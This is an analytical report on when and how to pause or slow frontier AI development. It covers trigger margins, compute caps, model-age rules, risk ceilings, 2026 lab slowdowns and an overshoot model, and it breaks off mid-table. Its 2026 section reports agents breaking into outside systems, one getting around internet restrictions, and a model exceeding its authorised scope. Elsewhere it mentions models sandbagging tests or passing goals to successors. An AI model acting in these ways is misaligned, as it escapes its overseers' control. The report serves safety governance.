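# Gradual Slowdowns and Safety Margins When the Right Moment to Pause AI Is Uncertain

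## What goes wrong when a pause starts too early or too late?

People who propose pausing or slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that it may become much more dangerous at some level of capability, and that researchers may not know how to control it by then. The main concern is the level at which AI can do most AI research itself. Companies already pursue what Fortune (2026) describes as recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build the next generation of models with little human intervention. Once AI can do most of this research, progress could run faster than anyone can test the results. Nobody knows exactly where that level lies, so a government or company that wants to stop short of it must use poor evidence to decide when to pause. It may pause too early to achieve much, or too late, after the danger has arrived.

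### Terms

The *threshold* is the dangerous level of capability. A common measure of capability is the *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Suppose a government estimates that the threshold is a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and orders a halt as soon as any model reaches 40 hours. The 40-hour level is the *trigger*, the measured level or event at which a restriction begins. The *safety margin* is the distance between the trigger and the estimated threshold, which in this example is two doublings of the time horizon.

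The speed of progress determines how many months that distance represents. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimates that the length of tasks models complete 80 percent of the time doubles every 4.2 months. Two doublings then take a little over eight months. Suppose the halt needs six months to come into force, and the true threshold was 80 hours all along. Models would pass 80 hours about four months after the trigger and reach about 110 hours by the time the halt began. Developers would have passed the true threshold before the restriction took effect, which is called *overshoot*. At the same pace, a misjudgment of a year means tasks about seven times as long.

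The halt in the example is a *pause*, a full stop to capability advances for a limited time. A *gradual slowdown* lets capability advance, but more slowly than it otherwise would. For instance, a rule might let the computing power ("compute") of the largest training runs double every year instead of every six months.

The *critical window* is the range of capability just below the threshold, where a month of safety work probably achieves the most. The Substack writer felipecalerof writes in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that AI can already speed up researchers' work in this window, and that they are close enough to the feared capability to experiment on it, for instance by deliberately producing a model with the dangerous trait. An *overhang* is unused potential, in chips or algorithms, that builds up while a limit is in force. If factories keep delivering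 better chips during a six-month ban on large training runs, the first run after the ban can bring an unusually large jump in capability.

Economist Li Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models a single AI company under regulation, defines *hazard* as the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. *State hazard* comes from having a model of a given capability in the world. It accrues with time, so a coding model in daily use has more chances to act against its developers' intentions in twelve months than in six. *Step hazard* comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accrues with capability gained. Training that coding model's successor carries the same step hazard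 whether it takes three months or nine.

Gan points out that slowing down leaves step hazard unchanged and adds months of state hazard. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues, and the steps still lie ahead when the pause ends. In this accounting, delay protects people only through the safety research they do in the extra months, which is why the date matters so much.

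### Starting too early

Safety researchers learn largely by experimenting on models, and the models available long before the threshold may differ from the ones that matter. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) includes this in a formal model of when to launch artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. He assumes that safety improves at a moderate rate while researchers have only precursors to study. Once AGI exists, they can study the real system and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom therefore assumes very rapid progress for some weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, then several years at roughly the old rate, and very little after that. On those assumptions, six months of research just after AGI appears improves safety far more than six months before.

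The rates are unmeasured assumptions, though. Bostrom's best moment to pause also falls after the dangerous system exists but before its full deployment. That timing suits someone who believes developers can hold such a system safely in the laboratory, but anyone who thinks much of the danger comes from training it has to pause earlier and accept less productive research.

An early pause can also shrink a developer's or country's *lead*, the number of months it can lose before a rival catches up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose judgments Gan adopts, puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A six-month pause would use half of that year. If the lead does not grow again, the leader will reach the critical window with much less time to spare.

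Worse, the early months of a pause may add no time in the critical window. A six-month stop delays later progress by six months, but development then passes through the window at its old speed. With an overhang, it could pass through faster, as felipecalerof argues. Stopping early also cuts off the evidence that would have shown where the window begins.

Acting too early can also do political damage. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes pausing too early, after which people conclude that the pause was pointless and are less willing to pause later, when it would have helped. The list separately includes calls for a pause that go unheeded. If no catastrophe follows, the people who gave the warning lose credibility, and later warnings get less attention. Bostrom notes that a failed call might also win more money for safety research. He gives no examples of either kind of backfire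 and doesn't estimate how often they occur. A false alarm probably does less damage when its advocates presented a pause as insurance against an unknown threshold than when they announced that disaster was near, because they have less to retract.

### Starting too late

Decision-makers who fear a false alarm can end up pausing too late. In early 2023, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it was becoming more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the company to an oil firm that plans to do everything right about climate change at some indefinite later date. He suspected that such a firm would tend to wait for a final proof of crisis that never comes. Even an honest developer faces a version of this problem, because as the threshold gets closer, the evidence for stopping grows clearer but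 the time left to act on it shrinks.

Pausing late is more dangerous when AI progress is accelerating. Gan's scenario runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the final model does research ten times as fast as the first on the same compute. If quadrupling compute doubles research speed, Gan's growth equation implies that about 4 percent of the total capability gain comes in the first three months and about half in the last three. Under other plausible assumptions about compute, the share in the last three months ranges from roughly 40 to 60 percent. The scenario rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the exact shares are not very reliable. But wherever AI speeds up AI research, pausing three months too late allows much more new capability near the end of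 the process than near the start, and step hazard rises with it.

A pause that starts too late still helps somewhat because it prevents further steps. But the dangerous model already exists, so it continues to pose a state hazard, meaning a risk that accumulates for as long as the model exists, and someone could steal it.

In Gan's model, pausing too late is the larger error mainly because it risks an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A government that pauses too early can lift the restriction and try again later, though with less goodwill and perhaps a smaller lead. Gan assumes a 75 percent chance of losing control if development continues at full speed, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project. If the chance is closer to 1 percent, the gap between the two errors is much smaller.

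Pausing too early can also do serious harm. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could harden into a permanent ban or drive the work to less scrupulous developers, and he counts deaths from diseases that advanced AI might have cured among the harms of delay. Pausing too late can do more harm than pausing too early, which justifies accepting some false alarms. How many depends on how much harm each one does and how uncertain the threshold is.

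### Why nobody can point to the threshold

The right moment to pause is highly uncertain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if developers build it under present conditions, wrote in TIME in 2023 that the key thresholds "may not be obvious" and that nobody can calculate in advance what happens when. One difficulty is that research automation arrives piecemeal. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aimed for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Yet The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports, from the company's own account, that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. From this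 evidence, observers could reasonably place the threshold eighteen months away or much further off.

METR, whose tests supply the time horizons, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. With those tasks, it could not reliably tell whether a model had reached the 40-hour trigger in the example above.

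Even a perfect measure of capability would not be enough to determine when to pause, because a model's danger also depends on how much its developers know about controlling it. Gan observes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers hazard. felipecalerof adds that the critical window probably has no clear start or end, and that researchers may not be sure they are in it when they are.

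### From the 2023 letter to the present options

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the first widely known proposal for a pause. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It did not try to find the threshold for pausing. It quoted OpenAI's own suggestion, from *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that the most advanced projects might at some point agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models", and added, "That point is now." The letter asked for a full stop, although the sentence it quoted described a limit on growth.

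In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders returned to the idea in *Governance of superintelligence*. They raised the possibility of a collective agreement to limit the growth of frontier capability, rather than compute, "to a certain rate per year". Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so a limit on compute growth leaves some progress unrestrained. Limiting capability growth, however, requires a reliable way to measure capability. OpenAI did not name a rate in either document.

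In the same TIME article, Yudkowsky explained that he declined to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a ceiling on training compute that governments would lower over the years as algorithms improved. Although the ceiling would fall gradually, it is meant to keep capabilities from advancing, so the proposal is a pause rather than a gradual slowdown.

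Later that year, forecasters, activists and researchers held an online debate about pausing. According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Pause For Thought*, the organisers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause. Some participants preferred what Alexander calls a *surgical pause*, which begins just before dangerous AI arrives and lasts almost as long as the lead over competitors. If China were two years behind, the pause would last just under two years. Alexander pointed out that people might not know when dangerous AI is about to arrive or how large the lead is. Supporters answered that one should be very conservative about both.

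Another contributor, whom Alexander credits only as an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab, wanted a *conditional pause* with no set date. Development would stop when a model reached a set level of riskiness in standard tests, "with some room for error built in", and resume once the developer had shown that the risk would not arise. One suggested trigger was a model that could do 80 percent of the subtasks needed to replicate itself, with 80 percent reliability. The room for error is a safety margin, but the proposal did not specify its size.

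By 2026, whether to slow AI development had become an active policy question. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on an essay that urged the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", and OpenAI briefly paused some of its training that summer.

This history has produced three options. A government or company can make one full pause, which gives researchers the most time at a single level of capability but depends most on choosing that level well. It can slow down gradually, which spreads the delay over a range of capability and depends less on a single date, but lets the frontier keep advancing. Or it can set the trigger below the estimated threshold, accepting more false alarms to reduce the risk of overshoot. An early trigger can start either a pause or a slowdown, which felipecalerof treats as stronger and weaker forms of the same measure. Although felipecalerof generally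 favours the slowdown, a full pause may still be right if harm jumps suddenly with capability, if safety work gains little from being close to the danger, if no early signs show where the danger lies, or if the necessary preparation takes longer than any slowdown could provide.

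## Which parts of AI development can be slowed by degrees?

A regulator who wants a gradual slowdown needs to limit something that can be reduced and later increased again. AI companies divide their computing power among capability research (which includes training new models), safety research, and *inference* (running finished models for customers). Several proposals limit the computing power used for capability research, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track ideas. Others restrict which models researchers may use, how much risk a company may create, or who may use a finished model.

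felipecalerof recommends layered caps and taxes on research compute, plus a separate tax on deployment. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) offers four options, the easiest first: a temporary pause, minimum compute shares for customers and safety research, a limit on the models that companies may use for research, and a ceiling on monthly risk. The group would adopt them roughly in that order, choosing only one of the middle two. It would start restricting development aggressively once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. It calls the proposals tentative and spent about a week on them.

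In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September that an extra year or two of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of progress, and their governments to seek wider agreement abroad. He did not ask anyone to halt training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, its provisions include a waiting period before new models can help build their successors, and safety standards that companies must meet before they advance further. Greg Casar, a US congressman, replied that slowing down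 was not enough and that the law should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

### A rising cap on single training runs

A government could cap the compute used in any one training run, setting a starting level and a rate of growth. The cap would be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips perform. Gan cites measurements showing that training compute has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If the cap doubled once a year instead, the largest run would be 4 times as big after two years, rather than 16 times. The government could tighten the cap by lowering the growth rate, and at a rate of zero the largest runs would stop growing.

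The cap takes effect as soon as a company plans a run above it. It is also the easiest of these measures to inspect. A large run uses a great many chips on a single job, and felipecalerof points out that a company would struggle to disguise it. An inspector mainly needs to see which jobs the big data centres are running and for how long.

Better algorithms weaken the cap. *Effective compute* is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. If new methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year, effective compute quadruples each year under a cap that doubles annually. Most of the experiments behind those methods would fall below the cap, because final training runs use only about 10 percent of research compute. felipecalerof takes that figure from an estimate for one lab in one year, with some support from smaller Chinese companies' accounts, so it could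 be quite different elsewhere.

The cap would still slow some algorithmic work, because certain methods only succeed in large models. According to felipecalerof, for example, step-by-step reasoning would not have worked well in a model the size of OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019. But a government that wants to slow algorithmic progress directly has to limit the experiments too.

### Caps and taxes on all research compute

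felipecalerof's main proposal is an annual cap on the compute that each company spends on research and development. A progressive tax applies below the cap, starting high enough to leave small companies alone. The limit on single training runs remains as a backstop, so that a company can't pour its whole allowance into one enormous run. Companies could earn a higher cap with an approved *safety case*, a documented argument that they can manage faster progress safely. That would give them a commercial reason to pay for safety research.

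With a cap, the government knows how much research compute companies will use but not what the restriction will cost them, while with a tax it knows the cost better than the quantity. felipecalerof therefore prefers caps for dangers that could arrive suddenly, such as a loss of control, and taxes for social harms that grow more smoothly. A tax at a fixed rate also slows companies less over time, because they will pay more to do AI research as it becomes more profitable. This weakening releases some of the overhang, but the government must keep raising the rate if it wants the same slowdown.

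Both measures take time to affect capability. The experiments that a company can't run this spring would have improved the models it trained later, so felipecalerof expects results in the medium to long term and relies on the training-run cap until then.

To enforce a cap on research compute, inspectors would have to add up the FLOP of every experiment, including failed ones. Companies already track this closely for their own purposes, and subtracting customer use from a company's total compute gives a rough check, though the check fails if the company records research as customer use. Some compute is also hard to classify, such as the compute one model uses to generate synthetic data for training another. felipecalerof would count any compute that the company controls and whose outputs help its research, including compute it buys from others. A company might still split itself into several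 firms to get several caps. Caps on individual companies would also constrain the leaders first and let followers catch up.

Officials may also be too slow to adjust the cap by hand. felipecalerof suggests automatic circuit-breakers that tighten the cap when a measurement passes a set level, or a schedule fixed in advance that applies unless somebody overrides it.

### How much does a compute cut slow research?

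Halving research compute probably slows research by less than half. A lab that loses chips can drop its least promising experiments first, and its researchers still have their ideas. They also seldom learn ten times as much from ten experiments run in parallel as from one, because the best next experiment often depends on the last result.

Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of research compute, so four times the compute makes research twice as fast. In Gan's scenario, an unrestricted lab spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research. If a rule cuts this to 7.7 percent, the lab keeps less than a sixth of its research compute, but its research slows only by a factor of √(50 ÷ 7.7), or about 2.5.

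Nobody has established that research speed rises with the square root of compute. If it rose with compute to the power 0.3, the same cut would slow research by a factor of 1.8, and with a power of 0.7 the factor would be 3.7, so a government aiming for a particular delay could miss it by a wide margin.

Growth in compute weakens the restriction further. Compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so a lab held to 7.7 percent has as much research compute as it started with after about 16 months. The table applies Gan's growth equation to the whole period from automated software engineering to AI that beats top experts, and it relies on both the square root and the AI Futures Project's judgments.

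| Share of compute for capability research | Slowdown at a given date, with the same model | Length of the whole period | Time spent in the upper half of the capability range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (full speed) | none | 18 months | 2.9 months |
| 25% | 1.4 times | 22 months | 3.3 months |
| 10% | 2.2 times | 28 months | 3.7 months |
| 7.7% | 2.5 times | 30 months | 3.8 months |
| 5% | 3.2 times | 33 months | 4.0 months |

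The cut to 7.7 percent adds 12 months, but about 11 of them come in the lower half of the capability range. By the time the restricted lab reaches the upper half, its compute has grown for those 11 extra months, which makes up for much of the cut. If the critical window lies near the top of the range, most of the delay from a fixed percentage comes too early. The AI Futures Project criticizes its own compute shares for this reason. A government could instead lower the percentage as models improve, or cap research compute at an absolute quantity, which does not grow as companies add chips. The absolute cap would keep more chips out of research, creating a larger overhang.

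### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project's second option sets *compute floors*, minimum shares of compute for particular uses. In its example, a company must use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The company keeps earning money from its existing models, which makes the restriction easier to bear. Regulators can raise or lower the percentages, and a customer floor of 100 percent amounts to a pause. Such a pause would still allow a little progress, because companies could stockpile training data beforehand and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient.

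Safety research sometimes produces ideas that also improve capability. The project assumes that this leakage is equivalent to another 5 percent of compute, which would put the company on the 10 percent row of the table.

Floors can cut research compute quickly, because companies only need to reassign chips. The project believes that the US government could already impose some form of slowdown with little setup time. Inspection is harder, because auditors have to confirm that the customers are real outside customers and that the company isn't getting research done through them. For example, an outside firm could use the company's models to generate training data and send it back. The project would therefore forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or to train on customer data. It would also give auditors the same access as a privileged employee, although harsh penalties and whistleblower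 protections might be enough at first.

Auditors would also struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much of the work is both. The project would therefore have companies publish the research, so that a company using its safety compute to improve capabilities would bear the whole cost and give its competitors the results. But companies may keep their best models and code out of the experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the research less informative about the systems that matter. The project would let auditors approve some redactions and would start with a safety-compute floor of about 5 percent, low enough to tolerate if all of it went to capability research. Regulators could raise the floor to 25 percent once the rules worked.

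Gan also studies a *safety floor* that doesn't slow development, because it takes compute from customers rather than from capability research. It increases safety work but adds no time to do it.

### A minimum age for models used in research

Under the third option, companies could use AI for AI research only if the model had finished training at least, perhaps, nine months earlier. Regulators would adjust the number of months. Researchers would have to go back to older tools on the first day, but this would have little effect while models were improving slowly.

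Requiring researchers to use an older model instead of the newest one slows research more as progress speeds up. The effect is small early on and large near the end, the opposite of a fixed compute share. Nine months into Gan's full-speed path, the newest model does research only 1.5 times as fast as the one that would replace it. At the end, researchers would have to swap a model that does research ten times as fast as the first model for one that is only about 1.5 times as fast as the first. The AI Futures Project's modelling shows the same contrast. The project adds that sceptics might accept the rule, because it has little effect if AI never speeds up research very much.

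The rule would also give outsiders a chance to find problems with a model, because the public would usually get to use it before the company could use it for research. And it would delay when an untrustworthy model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

Amodei's "speed limit" on AI that improves itself is similar but has a much shorter wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14. Near the end of Gan's full-speed path, the newest model does research about ten times as fast as the first, a 14-day-old model about seven times, and a 90-day-old model about three times. These comparisons ignore how the rule itself would change the path, and they treat improvement as continuous, although companies release models in jumps. Even with these caveats,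 14 days is a weak limit, but Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. METR, which also tests Anthropic's models, has found that they were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, so AI's contribution to building better AI, which he wants to slow, already matters.

To enforce any such rule, auditors must decide whether what a model is doing counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project would like exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies exploited them. The rule could also be based on a model's measured capability instead of its age, though that would be more complicated.

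### Ceilings on risk or capability

The AI Futures Project's fourth option limits estimated danger directly, instead of using compute or model age as a proxy. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations in a coming period will lead to an irreversible loss of human control. A regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company, and hold each company below a monthly ceiling of, for example, 1 percent. In Gan's version, a company that reaches the ceiling slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed compute into safety research. The regulator tightens the rule by lowering the ceiling.

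Rules on compute fix the length of the delay but leave the level of risk uncertain, and a ceiling on risk does the reverse. A ceiling also rewards companies for safety measures other than delay. A company could lower its assessed risk by withdrawing a model caught trying to pass its own goals to a successor, or by choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read. It could go faster when the assessors were confident in its safeguards.

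The 1 percent figure comes from the same worked example as Gan's 75 percent chance of losing control. The project supposes that regulation might reduce this chance to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China, and divides the remaining risk among three companies. If each company's risk averages 1 percent a month for 18 months, the total is about 42 percent. If the slowdown extends the period to 30 months, the same average gives about 60 percent, so a government that lengthens the period also has to lower the monthly risk limit. The project describes 1 percent as enormously high and compares it with the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours.

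This is the hardest lever to inspect. No instrument measures the hazard, so assessors would need employee-level access and considerable judgment. The project says existing assessments fall short, noting that METR's report on AI companies contains no numerical estimate of risk. Companies would press assessors for lower numbers, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute rule leaves less room for either. Finding and training assessors would also take time, so the project puts simpler restrictions first.

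Amodei's outside evaluators could supply some of the necessary access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had nearly the same access as Anthropic employees since mid-October. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomed Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments but wrote that neither company gives evaluators the full access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect.

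Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes how the limits would rise as confidence in safety techniques grew. Before a model passed each limit, its developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, the developer would have to show that people can still monitor how the model works. OpenAI did not say who would enforce these rules.

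OpenAI would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the values are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. The AI Futures Project prefers something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, with some of the tests kept private. A company might train its models to do badly on purpose, but auditors could retrain them on research tasks and see whether hidden ability appeared. Regulators also need such a measure for the compute rules, because without one they can't tell whether a given percentage is slowing anything.

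### Staged or taxed deployment

A company can also release a finished model by degrees, first to a few trusted customers or with certain abilities switched off. These limits take effect on the day of release, and the company can widen access as tests go well. An inspector needs to know who has access and check that the restrictions on everyone else work.

felipecalerof's deployment tax rises with a model's capability and addresses unemployment rather than catastrophe. The idea is that stronger models are more likely to replace workers, while weaker ones help them. If job losses turned out to follow the amount of AI use instead, a flat tax would make more sense, and if no losses appeared there would be no reason to tax at all. The tax authority would have to measure both use and capability. It also couldn't set the rate very high, because customers would switch to *open-weight models*, which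 anyone can download and run on their own computers.

Neither a tax nor staged release does much to slow research. A tax acts only indirectly, by reducing the revenue that pays for the next model. Staged release limits the state hazard from outside users but not the step hazard of training a stronger model. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, drew a similar distinction in reply to Amodei's first essay. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If a company withholds a model but keeps using it internally, its own researchers move further ahead of what outsiders have seen. A minimum age for research models would tend to reduce that lead.

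### What companies slowed in 2026

The slowdowns of 2026 were voluntary, and most came after something went wrong. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

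OpenAI briefly paused one kind of training and diverted some of its staff. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it also moved resources to safety. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* says that it stopped 25 percent of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

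Anthropic made a similar choice. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said that it had paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. It also halted cybersecurity tests run by outsiders. A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

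OpenAI limited access to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, because the model reached a threshold set in advance. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability, and on 1 September the company named Astra the first model to reach it. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The general rollout began two days later with a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to widen access in stages but set no date for lifting the restriction. The restriction slowed the deployment of one set of abilities and left the rest of the release almost on time.

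OpenAI's broadest stop came later that month, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. By 25 September OpenAI had stopped the affected run and said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) gives this account, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, but gave no measurable condition. At the start of December, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reported that it was still unclear whether the pause had ended.

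OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI based the decision on test results before release, so it acted earlier than if it had waited for an outside incident. But it had already trained the model, so shelving it kept it from customers without undoing the gain in capability.

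An incident is hard to dispute as a trigger for a slowdown, and in these cases it produced a response within weeks. But it comes only after a model has done something wrong, and the next failure may be too large to serve as a warning. Tests can trigger a slowdown sooner if they measure the right thing.

Anthropic says that no incident prompted its latest slowdown. The company delayed *pretraining*, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) and moved more staff to security, where they found and fixed over 18,000 problems in the company's internal systems. Amodei says that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security in January.

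## How far below the estimated threshold should a trigger be set?

A trigger based on tests can start a pause before any model has done harm, but only if it is set far enough below the estimated threshold. The margin has to allow for the progress developers make before the pause takes effect and for the chance that the true threshold is lower than the estimate. A wider margin gives more protection against both, but it also means giving up more progress.

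A small model illustrates the trade-off. Its inputs are invented, except for a pace of progress close to the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, so the results show how the quantities depend on each other but not where a government should set its trigger.

### The chance of overshoot

This section measures capability in doublings of the time horizon and assumes that the true threshold follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the estimate, with a standard deviation of s doublings. If the estimate is 160 hours and s is 2, the threshold has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 40 and 640 hours. Capability grows by g doublings a month. The trigger is set m doublings below the estimate, and development stops L months after models reach the trigger.

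In those L months capability grows by gL doublings, so development stops gL − m doublings above the estimate, or below it if the number is negative. Developers overshoot if the true threshold is lower than that. The chance is

P(overshoot) = Φ((gL − m)/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a quantity with a normal distribution falls below a point x standard deviations above its mean.

Suppose there is a doubling every four months (g = 0.25), stopping takes three months (L = 3), and the threshold estimate has a standard deviation of two doublings (s = 2). With no margin, development stops 0.75 doublings above the estimate, and the chance of overshoot is Φ(0.375), or about 65 percent. With a margin of four doublings, development stops 3.25 doublings (1.6 standard deviations) below the estimate, and the chance of overshoot falls to about 5 percent.

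| Margin | Trigger, if the estimate is 160 hours | Chance of overshoot | Cost in months of progress | Reduction in the chance per extra month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 doublings | 160 hours | 65% | 0 | – |
| 2 doublings | 40 hours | 27% | 8 | 4.8 points |
| 4 doublings | 10 hours | 5% | 16 | 2.7 points |
| 6 doublings | 2.5 hours | 0.4% | 24 | 0.6 points |

The drawback of the margin is that it brings the stop forward by m/g months. Each further month reduces risk by less. The first eight months remove 38 percentage points of risk and the last eight remove fewer than five, because the threshold is unlikely to be that far below the estimate.

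The 40-hour trigger in the earlier example combined a margin of two doublings with a six-month stop. If s is 2, this leaves about a 40 percent chance of overshoot.

### Slow detection and slow stopping

Every month between the trigger and the stop uses up part of the margin. With a margin of four doublings, the chance of overshooting the threshold is about 2 percent if development stops at once, 5 percent if stopping takes three months, 11 percent if it takes six and 31 percent if it takes a year.

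The delay starts when a model reaches the trigger, even if nobody has noticed yet. It includes the wait for the next test, the time to check the result and reach a decision, and the time to shut down training. If a company tests every three months, three months may pass before anyone starts to deliberate. The company could then halt its training within days, but a government that still had to pass a law could easily need a year.

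If the regulator knows how long stopping will take, it can lower the trigger by a quarter of a doubling for each month of delay. Development then ends at the same capability as it would have without the delay. The risk comes from delays that are longer than planned.

Faster progress has the same effect as a longer delay. If capability were doubling every month by the time models reached the trigger, taking three months to stop would use up three of the four doublings, and the chance of overshoot would again be 31 percent. In Gan's accelerating scenario, the monthly hazard at full speed first exceeds the ceiling after about 13 months. If the company then needed three months to stop, Gan's growth equation implies that capability would rise from about 35 to 61 percent of the range, far more than in the scenario's first three months. A regulator therefore has to base the margin on the speed of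 progress it expects after the trigger, which may be much higher than the speed it has observed.

Errors in the tests also raise the chance of overshoot. Random error raises it slightly. If the measured time horizon has a standard deviation of one doubling around the true one, the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2 doublings, and a margin of four doublings leaves a 7 percent chance of overshoot instead of 5 percent. Consistent error has a larger effect. If testers always underestimate models by one doubling, for instance because users later find better ways to prompt them, the chance rises to 13 percent.

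### The best margin

To choose among these margins, the regulator has to decide how bad an overshoot would be. Let C be the number of months of progress it would give up to avoid a certain overshoot. If an overshoot leads to catastrophe one time in ten, and avoiding a catastrophe is worth 1,000 months of progress, C is 100. The best margin is the value of m, at or above zero, that minimises

C·Φ((gL − m)/s) + m/g

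The first term is the expected harm from overshoot and the second is the cost of the margin. One more doubling of margin costs 1/g months, which is four months here. It lowers the chance of overshoot by about φ(z)/s, where φ is the normal density (the height of the bell curve) and z = (m − gL)/s is the number of standard deviations between the stopping point and the estimate. The regulator should widen the margin until the last bit is worth exactly what it costs, which happens when

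φ(z) = s/(gC)

Solving for the margin gives m = gL + s·√(2 ln(gC/(s√(2π)))).

If an overshoot is as bad as losing 100 months of progress (C = 100), the best margin is about 4.3 doublings, or 17 months, which leaves a 3.7 percent chance of overshoot. If it is ten times as bad (C = 1,000), the best margin is only about eight months longer, at about 6.3 doublings or 25 months, and the chance falls to 0.3 percent. If an overshoot is less bad than losing about 20 months of progress, no margin is worth having.

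C is itself a guess, and underestimating it is worse than overestimating it. If the regulator sets the margin for C = 100 when the true figure is 1,000, its total expected loss is about 26 months higher than necessary. If it sets the margin for 1,000 when the true figure is 100, the excess is about 5 months. A regulator unsure which figure is right should therefore choose a margin closer to the one for 1,000.

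### Why more uncertainty can justify a smaller margin

In this model, a regulator who knows less about the threshold should set the trigger further below the estimate, but only up to a point.

| Uncertainty (s) | Best margin if C = 100 | Chance of overshoot left | Best margin if C = 1,000 | Chance of overshoot left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
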